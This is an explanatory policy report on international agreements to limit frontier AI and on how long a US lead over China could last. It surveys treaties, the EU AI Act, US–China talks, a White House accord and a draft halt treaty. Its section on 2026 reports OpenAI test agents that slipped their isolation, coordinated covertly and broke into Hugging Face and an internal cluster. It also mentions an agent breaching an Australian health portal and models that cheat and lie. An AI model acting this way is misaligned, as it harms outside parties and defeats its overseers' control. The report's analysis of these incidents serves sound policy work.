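# Binding international agreements on frontier AI, and whether a technology lead can last

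## What a binding agreement and a technology lead are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A handful of companies do that work, most of them American and the rest mainly Chinese. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits how capable their systems may be. Some proposals would stop development short of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Others would only slow development down. The US government opposes such limits and holds that the leading country should keep its lead. A government deciding whether to sign an agreement has to judge both whether states could bind themselves to limits and whether a lead in this technology can last.

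### What goes into a frontier model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer runs text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. Anyone who copies the file has the model without repeating the work of developing it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to run, and their models are called "open-weight". Developers can also get part of a stronger model's ability without its weights by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

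Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2×10^25 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Regulators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The EU's AI Act, as Epoch AI notes, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks".

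The operations run on specialised chips, which analysts usually count in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A site that size draws around a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and takes about two years to build. Developers use only some of their chips for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's total in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, split about evenly between research and serving its users.

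People and ideas make up the rest. An older Epoch AI cost study, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, put hardware at 47–67% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, research staff at 29–49% and energy at only 2–6%. The staff produce algorithms, in the broad sense of better training methods, data and model designs, which let a developer get more capability out of the same number of operations.

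Outsiders can count some of these inputs far better than others. A building that draws a gigawatt of power is hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Chips are harder to track because they are small and can be moved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports and similar records, which give totals but not locations. When Epoch AI opened its register of large sites, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reported that the 13 American sites listed accounted for only about 15% of the computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Data on China are less complete, and the US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds.

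Satellites can't detect algorithms, and a good one may be simple enough to explain in a conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave this as a reason for blacking out parts of an outside report on its progress in November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a statement by co-founder Sam McCandlish that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". Compute is therefore the natural thing for an agreement to limit, but part of a country's strength in AI is something inspectors couldn't count.

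### What makes an agreement binding

A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates obligations under international law. The central rule of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is that parties must perform a treaty in force in good faith. A state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. Whether a document is binding depends mainly on whether the states meant to bind themselves, rather than on its title.

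A state normally consents to a major treaty in two steps. It first signs, which endorses the text and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It later ratifies, once it has the approval its constitution requires, which is a two-thirds vote of the Senate in the United States and a decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in China. A state may sign a treaty and never ratify it. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 and still has not ratified it, though it accepts many of the convention's rules as customary law.

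If a state breaches a binding agreement, the injured state may demand that the breach stop, claim reparation, and withhold something it owes the violator in return. After a serious breach, it may suspend or end the treaty. There is no world police force to enforce the agreement, and international courts can hear the dispute only if both sides have accepted their jurisdiction. A binding agreement is also not necessarily irrevocable, since arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw on a few months' notice.

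The main penalty for a violation, then, is that the other side is no longer bound. That works reasonably well when the violator gains little before being discovered. With AI the violator might gain a great deal, since a state that discovers a rival's secret training run is free to race again but starts from behind. Two terms that recur in the debate come from this worry. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, and breakout time is the time between breaking the agreement and gaining the capability it forbids. An agreement holds up best when verification is quick and breakout time is long.

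Most of what governments and companies have promised about AI falls short of this standard. A political declaration, even a sincere one, gives no state a legal claim if another changes its mind. A channel for talks doesn't limit AI development either. VOA reports that after a summit in late September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to continue talks on AI and to set up a line for warning each other of dangerous incidents. (The US calls this the Super Intelligence Dialogue; its government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) The report mentions no obligation for either country to build less.

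Company pledges do even less to bind states, since no state has made them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he heads, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Business Standard, which also points out that a company that slows down alone can lose ground to its rivals. A company can withdraw its pledge, but the pledge can still do some good, because evaluators inside the company will learn things that a treaty inspector would one day need to know.

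Some national laws also apply abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and American export controls (rules on what may be sold to whom abroad) cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. These laws are enforced through courts and fines, which most treaties lack. But the state that passed them can repeal them on its own, and they create no obligations from that state to any other.

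### What a lead is

The leader is the state ahead in frontier AI, at present the United States, and the follower is its nearest rival, China. The gap between them is usually expressed as the number of months the follower's models take to reach a level the leader's models have already reached. Epoch AI measures this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged in April 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

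The size of the American lead over China depends on what is measured. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) described the gap as largely closed. The United States is far ahead in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10% in China. Economic use is just as lopsided, to the extent that revenue reflects it, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

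These numbers can all be right, because the percentage and the months differ largely in their units. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 with a score of 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, when the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro, stood at 154.0. The gap of 9.4 points was only 6% of the American score, but it equaled about eight months of progress, since the frontier was then advancing by about 14 points a year. Release dates give a similar lag, as OpenAI's o4-mini had reached 144.9 in mid-April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek-V3.2 came out.

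Even the gap in months depends on how analysts measure it. Models come out at irregular intervals and rarely score exactly the same, so an analyst has to compare the follower's model with the next one above it, the next one below it, or a smooth curve through all of them. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the curve because the other two overstate or understate the gap. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, the same 9.4 points would amount to four months, and a follower that stayed eight months behind would trail by twice as much capability.

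Developers differ in how much capability they get from their compute. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 appeared within a month of each other in early 2025 and scored almost the same on the index, though by Epoch AI's estimates Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much training compute. R1 reasons at length before it answers, which probably explains part of this. Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, because a company that gives its weights away earns little from those who run them on their own machines. For a government that fears a cyberattack, the capability lead in months is probably the best guide. A government that cares about growth should give more weight to compute and use, since a model does little for an economy without the chips to run it for millions of people.

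The size of a country's technology lead is a poor predictor of how long it will last. An advantage is durable if the follower cannot undo it by investing, copying or waiting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Nobody has such a lead today. Later sections use economic models to consider whether the present lead will grow or shrink.

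### Why the question became urgent in 2026

For years AI companies improved their models mainly by adding compute and people. During 2026 the models took over a growing share of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and found that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving almost twice as fast as before. The central estimate was a factor of 1.9, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but this estimate comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves less weight than the test scores. AI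 use is also growing at OpenAI, where the value of researchers' coding-agent usage has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

In the full version of this process, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their own successors. OpenAI says the fully autonomous form is not happening yet. Even the partial form could quickly extend a lead, and it shortens the time available to negotiate an agreement.

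The other cause was an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It meant the agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps) to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used an internal software store as a message board, where they traded discoveries and divided up the work. Most of the exercises they discussed there came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. They then looked for the answers outside. On 10 July one agent found publicly exposed credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test materials, and shared them with the others. From 11 July the agents broke into the company's servers.

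Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system, but did not know whose it was. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's defenders first tried a leading American model, but its guardrails hindered them, and they ended up using an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July. The company connected this to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

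The damage was small. The agents obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected. Most of the agents did not need what they were looking for, because they already had the answers but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. People were alarmed because no human had directed any of this, and because one team at OpenAI had noticed some of the early signs in late May but their significance did not reach those who handled the July response. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so such incidents are not confined to company networks or to one country.

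Amodei's essay followed in September. It argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, but President Trump did not. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins".

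### How the two questions meet

Trump's answer makes sense if the lead will last and is worth having. A leader gives up a great deal by accepting a limit if it believes this, but much less if it expects the follower to catch up within a few years anyway. In that case, a limit on both may even preserve some of its advantage.

While the follower hopes to catch up, it is likely to see a freeze at today's positions as a trap. Once it expects to fall further behind, a halt becomes attractive, provided it trusts the leader to stop as well. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. Suspicion adds to the difficulty. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which read Amodei's proposal as an attempt to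 hold China back and keep it out of AI governance.

The size of a lead also determines how long a country could slow down alone without losing first place. If a leader eight months ahead works at half speed for a year while the follower keeps its pace, the leader makes six months' progress, the follower makes twelve, and the lead falls to two months. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. If the published estimates of the gap are right, the United States could not give up that much time alone and stay ahead, so a slowdown on that scale would need China to slow down too.

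## The international rules in force and what they leave out

Governments have written one treaty on AI, which is still waiting for ratifications, and the European Union has passed a large law of its own. The rest consists of declarations, expert panels, talks and promises. Most of these texts deal with how people use AI or how companies release it, and few cover its development.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Content | Enforcement | Limit on development |
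|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Nobody until it enters into force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI | A conference of the parties, without sanctions | No |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that put models on the EU market | Documentation, testing, incident reports, security | Fines; withdrawal from the market | No, but extra duties above 10^25 FLOP |
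| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Nobody | Yearly scientific report and discussion | None | No |
| AI summit declarations (2023–2026) | Nobody | Shared principles; company pledges | None | Only in the companies' own pledges |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed by China, 2025) | Nobody, as a proposal | Cooperation, common standards, wider access | None proposed | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (2026) | Nobody legally | Talks; warnings of serious incidents | None | No |
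| White House accord (2026) | Nobody legally; six companies signed | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | None | No |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. By 23 October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May.

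The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately, so the missing ratifications will probably have to come from the fifteen other Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, which makes February 2027 the earliest possible date.

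Once it does, each party will have to make sure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That includes assessing risks and giving people a remedy when AI harms them. For other private companies, a party may apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

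The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law. The convention excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore mostly does not cover a company that trains a frontier model in its own data centre, whatever the model can do. One article requires parties to consider a moratorium or ban, but only on particular uses of AI, and each party decides for itself.

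Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, credits the convention with flexible, technology-neutral principles but expects the exemptions to limit its effect. Figueroa (2025), in *The Drawbacks of International Law in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is more critical and finds that the convention's 36 articles collect familiar principles without addressing the substance of AI risks. That criticism is fair for frontier AI, though the drafters had a different aim, which was to protect people from the misuse of AI by governments and companies.

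Few governments have ratified even this convention, partly because signing already gets them credit for supporting the first binding AI treaty without requiring much change at home yet. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means roughly "easy to sign, harder to keep", draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". Ratification takes parliamentary time and perhaps new legislation. It would also set up the conference of the parties, which could not punish anyone but would interpret the text and monitor how governments carried it out.

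### The EU's AI Act and other domestic laws

The AI Act is the most demanding law on frontier models now in force. Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Once a model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk, its developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

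These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, did not change these dates. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. No other instrument in the table gives an authority comparable powers over a frontier developer.

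Developers may train models above the Act's 10^25 compute threshold, but they must do more paperwork and testing. xAI's Grok 4 took about fifty times that much compute. The Act applies mainly to models placed on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before release, as well as military and national security uses. Its preamble also leaves out models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. This focus on the market made more sense when models did little before release. Models now speed up their developers' research, as METR found at Anthropic, so the most consequential use of a new model may come before any customer sees it.

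Other domestic laws work similarly. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for many services before they open to the public. Neither limits how capable a model can be. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) notes that a US federal executive order of June 2026 paired innovation with security and rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

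### Summits and UN bodies

The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. The declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but did not require the signatories to take any action.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to setting a limit. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The wording is strong enough for a treaty, but each company sets its own threshold, decides whether a model has crossed it and may rewrite its policy afterwards.

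Governments then moved away from safety. About 60 countries signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The United States did sign the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, whose terms suited it better. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, contrasts Bletchley's heavy focus on safety with New Delhi's emphasis on "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. More countries have thus stayed involved in the summits, partly because the declarations commit them to less. The next summit is due in Geneva in June 2027.

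Nearly every country belongs to the United Nations, and its aims for AI are correspondingly modest. All 193 member states of UNESCO, its cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, which Figueroa notes is non-binding. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel must summarise the evidence in a yearly report without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

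A panel like this can still matter because governments will not negotiate limits on a danger unless they agree that it exists. A report by experts from many regions is harder for China or the United States to dismiss as the other's propaganda. But the United States, which leads in the technology, has already distanced itself from the panel by voting against its membership in February 2026.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, calls China the first major power to formally propose such a body, and compares the need for one with the need that led to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison overstates the proposal, since that agency inspects nuclear sites and Li's plan was about cooperation, common standards and access for developing countries.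 Browne (2026), in *China's maritime playbook for AI*, sees the proposal as part of a contest for influence, in which Beijing wants emerging economies to depend on Chinese open-source models while Washington gathers richer countries into a supply-chain group called Pax Silica. The opening text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is also political, with governments affirming "our shared commitment" to prosperity and economic security.

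### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement between the United States and China, the leader and the follower, would cover most frontier development, so their direct talks matter despite being brief. The two countries had one relevant understanding before 2026. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting.

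Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026. The White House announced a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China confirmed the channel in its statement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American work to China while his country was ahead.

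Neither government has explained how the channel will work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests a reporting window of about 72 hours and a shared definition of incidents that would include stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, deception that defeats safety measures and serious loss of control.

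The Hugging Face intrusion shows why it matters when the 72 hours start. OpenAI took nine days to connect the intrusion to its own agents and disclosed its part a day later. If the period starts at discovery, OpenAI was well within it, but another government would still have waited ten days for the warning. If it starts at the event, a company could miss the deadline before it knows that anything has happened. For the rule to work, companies would also have to report quickly to their own governments, because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

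On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks, described a somewhat larger agenda in a speech in New York. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes him as expecting the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He added that the two sides should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would not commit either government to act on the results, but if both used similar tests, they would have a common way to describe a dangerous model.

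Trump and Xi met again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November. Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. On its face this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. It is also something new for China, which did not endorse the non-binding blueprint from a 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul, although the United States did. (More than 90 countries had sent participants, as The Just Security Podcast reported.)

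But VOA did not find the Shenzhen understanding in any written statement from the talks. Without a text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means that a human chooses each target or only switches the system on. The understanding also does not limit development, since a country could build any model it liked and still comply by keeping an officer involved. Trump also repeated in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

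No further agreement had followed by 5 December. The two presidents expected to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington was hollowing out the wider G20 agenda, so all twenty members are unlikely to agree on a text about AI.

A hotline between the US and China seems worth having even without agreed limits on AI. Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks it may be the minimum on which such divided countries can agree, and that an emergency could come before a comprehensive treaty does. A government that sees an AI agent attacking its hospitals may suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But the explanation comes only after the agent has escaped, and a hotline does nothing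 to make escapes rarer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, about three weeks after company leaders began openly calling for a slowdown, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, at a White House meeting in early August, officials and companies had tried to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models.

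The National Law Review describes the accord's four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
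3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This is how banks and public companies already manage risk, and the first layer extends to training, where the EU's law is weakest. However, the signers wrote only that they "believe each company should implement" the layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments, explains that government lawyers would strike both "believe" and "should" from an agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The companies use "will" only once, when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

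By law, an agreement that CFIUS makes with a company to reduce a security risk must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord fails the enforcement requirement because it has no penalties and no agency in charge. American regulators can sometimes act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, but a statement of belief gives them little basis for doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Even with stricter wording, it would create no duty between states. No Chinese company signed it.

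It also leaves open who may serve as auditors, who chooses and pays them, what they test, and whether anyone outside the company reads the results. The companies also haven't agreed what a board must do after a bad report. These gaps would matter even in a binding version. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders with real access can learn a great deal, but that the company may redact much of it before publication.

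Defenders of the accord see it as a sensible start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, while granting that questions remain. According to the National Law Review, developers understand their systems better than regulators do, and detailed technical rules go out of date quickly, so a requirement to have effective controls and prove it to an outsider may last longer than a rule about how to build a model. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the one-page document would have served as a first draft. Until then, a signer that finds the audits inconvenient can stop them, and its competitors would have a commercial reason to do the same.

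### Where the rules run out

Suppose a leading company in either country starts a training run that its own engineers think may produce a system they cannot control, and plans to use the model only in its own research. The Council of Europe's convention is not in force, and it would not cover this work if it were. The EU has little power over a model that stays off its market. An American company might have signed the accord, which would mean it had stated a belief that it should have controls. The incident channel opens after something has gone wrong. The company's own government could stop the run if it had the domestic powers and wished to use them, but no other state would have a specific AI agreement to invoke.

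The instruments fail here for different reasons, and adding more of the same kind would not help much. The broadest ones are voluntary, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) found the same pattern in earlier initiatives. The binding ones apply only once a system is used or released. No body has the right to inspect data centres in both countries. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, draws on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, to argue that treaties are hard to sustain because no credible mechanism exists to check what developers claim about their training runs.

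General international law covers some uses of AI because most of its rules do not depend on the technology involved. The International Court of Justice has held that the ban on the use of force and the laws of war apply to all kinds of weapons, according to a Just Security article. A state may not use AI agents to coerce another state or cause physical damage on its territory, just as it may not use soldiers or hackers to do so. States also arguably have a duty of care over the AI agents they allow companies to develop and deploy on their territory, according to another Just Security article.

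That duty, which lawyers call due diligence, is the most promising of the existing rules for frontier AI, but it is weaker than it sounds. In the case of the OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government health data portal, Australia could not simply blame the United States, because international law does not normally treat a private company's conduct as its government's. Australia would have to show that the US government knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. It is unclear which steps would count as reasonable, because no accepted standard of care exists for training a frontier model. It is also unclear which court would decide, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

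The international rules on compensation are no clearer. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that scholars have worked much harder on how to prevent AI harm than on who should pay for it, especially when it crosses borders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* sees a need for shared rules on attribution and responsibility, and suggests the UN as a place to coordinate them. Liability might make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, but it is poorly suited to a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to pay.

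Some lawyers therefore want new rules as well as better use of the old ones. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the company leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama. One practical objection is that nobody could tell whether a developer was obeying the rules. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) responds that law can constrain both development and deployment in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. If Martin and Kelly are right, states could turn something like the accord's four layers into an international obligation, with each government answerable for the companies in its territory.

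Countries without frontier AI companies could still set conditions for entering their markets. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to join EU members in admitting AI companies only after mandatory testing and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency. The combined market would be large enough to hurt a company that stayed out, and the plan could start without agreement from Washington or Beijing. Like the AI Act, however, it would not stop a company from building a more capable model and keeping it at home.

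## The case for a treaty that halts the path to superintelligence

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of more capable AI until someone knows how to control it. Their most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with a commentary, and borrows many provisions from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to sign soon, but wanted a text ready if leaders became alarmed.

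### Why a lead might be worth nothing

Nuclear weapons are useful to the country that owns them because people decide when to use them. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that a superintelligence would instead pursue its own objectives, with no human in control. If he is right, the United States and China would both lose everything no matter which of them built it first, so each gains by stopping if the other stops too.

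Scher and colleagues expect developers to lose control because of how they make these systems. Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line, and they can't reliably read its goals in its weights or set them by hand. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The argument is that a company that can't fix this is unlikely to manage a system that can outwit it. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents, but a failed superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 is further evidence that developers do not fully control even today's models, but it is much weaker evidence about how a far more capable system would behave.

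The companies' main answer is to have AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues grant that this might work if developers were far more cautious than they are now. But early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and developers would have to trust stronger ones before anyone had solved it.

The conclusion also depends on how likely a loss of control is. MIRI's *Summary* calls catastrophe the most likely outcome of building superintelligence with present methods, and on that view a lead is worth nothing. Scher and colleagues also argue from a lower figure, the roughly 10% chance of extinction that many experts give. At 10%, the winner would probably survive and gain enormous power, and a government might prefer that gamble to letting its rival take it. Scher and colleagues reply that states do not accept anything like a 10% chance of catastrophe in other fields, such as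 nuclear power. This is a good argument for a halt, but a different one, because a lead would then have some value, though not enough to justify the risk. Each side would therefore be tempted to cheat, which is why so much of the draft concerns inspection.

A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

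### What the draft agreement requires

Article I of the draft treaty obliges each party not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from doing so, and to help (or at least not obstruct) reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test whether a system meets this definition, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its numerical limits is aimed at superintelligence. This means the parties do not have to argue about intent.

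| Activity | Rule | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned | GPT-4 took about 20 times as much, Grok 4 about 500 times |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned | A tenth of the limit for new models |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits | Needs approval and monitoring | One to three weeks on 16 H100s |
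| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster | Registration and a monitored site | About $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 |

Article III makes the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each can veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other countries may join the agreement and perhaps the Council, but Article XIV lets the Council amend the text for everyone. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily sign alongside China, but it could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

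Article IV covers training. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must submit the code, give access to the data and estimate the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the run may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities, and it can allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Under Article XIII, it can also test the finished model to see whether the thresholds are still low enough.

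The next three articles deal with chips. Within 120 days, each party must find every cluster above the cutoff, bring it into a declared site and register it. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models. Monitors track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they cannot monitor must stop making them. Inspectors, cameras and power readings help show what the chips are doing. If the technical body can't tell, the owner must switch the chips off.

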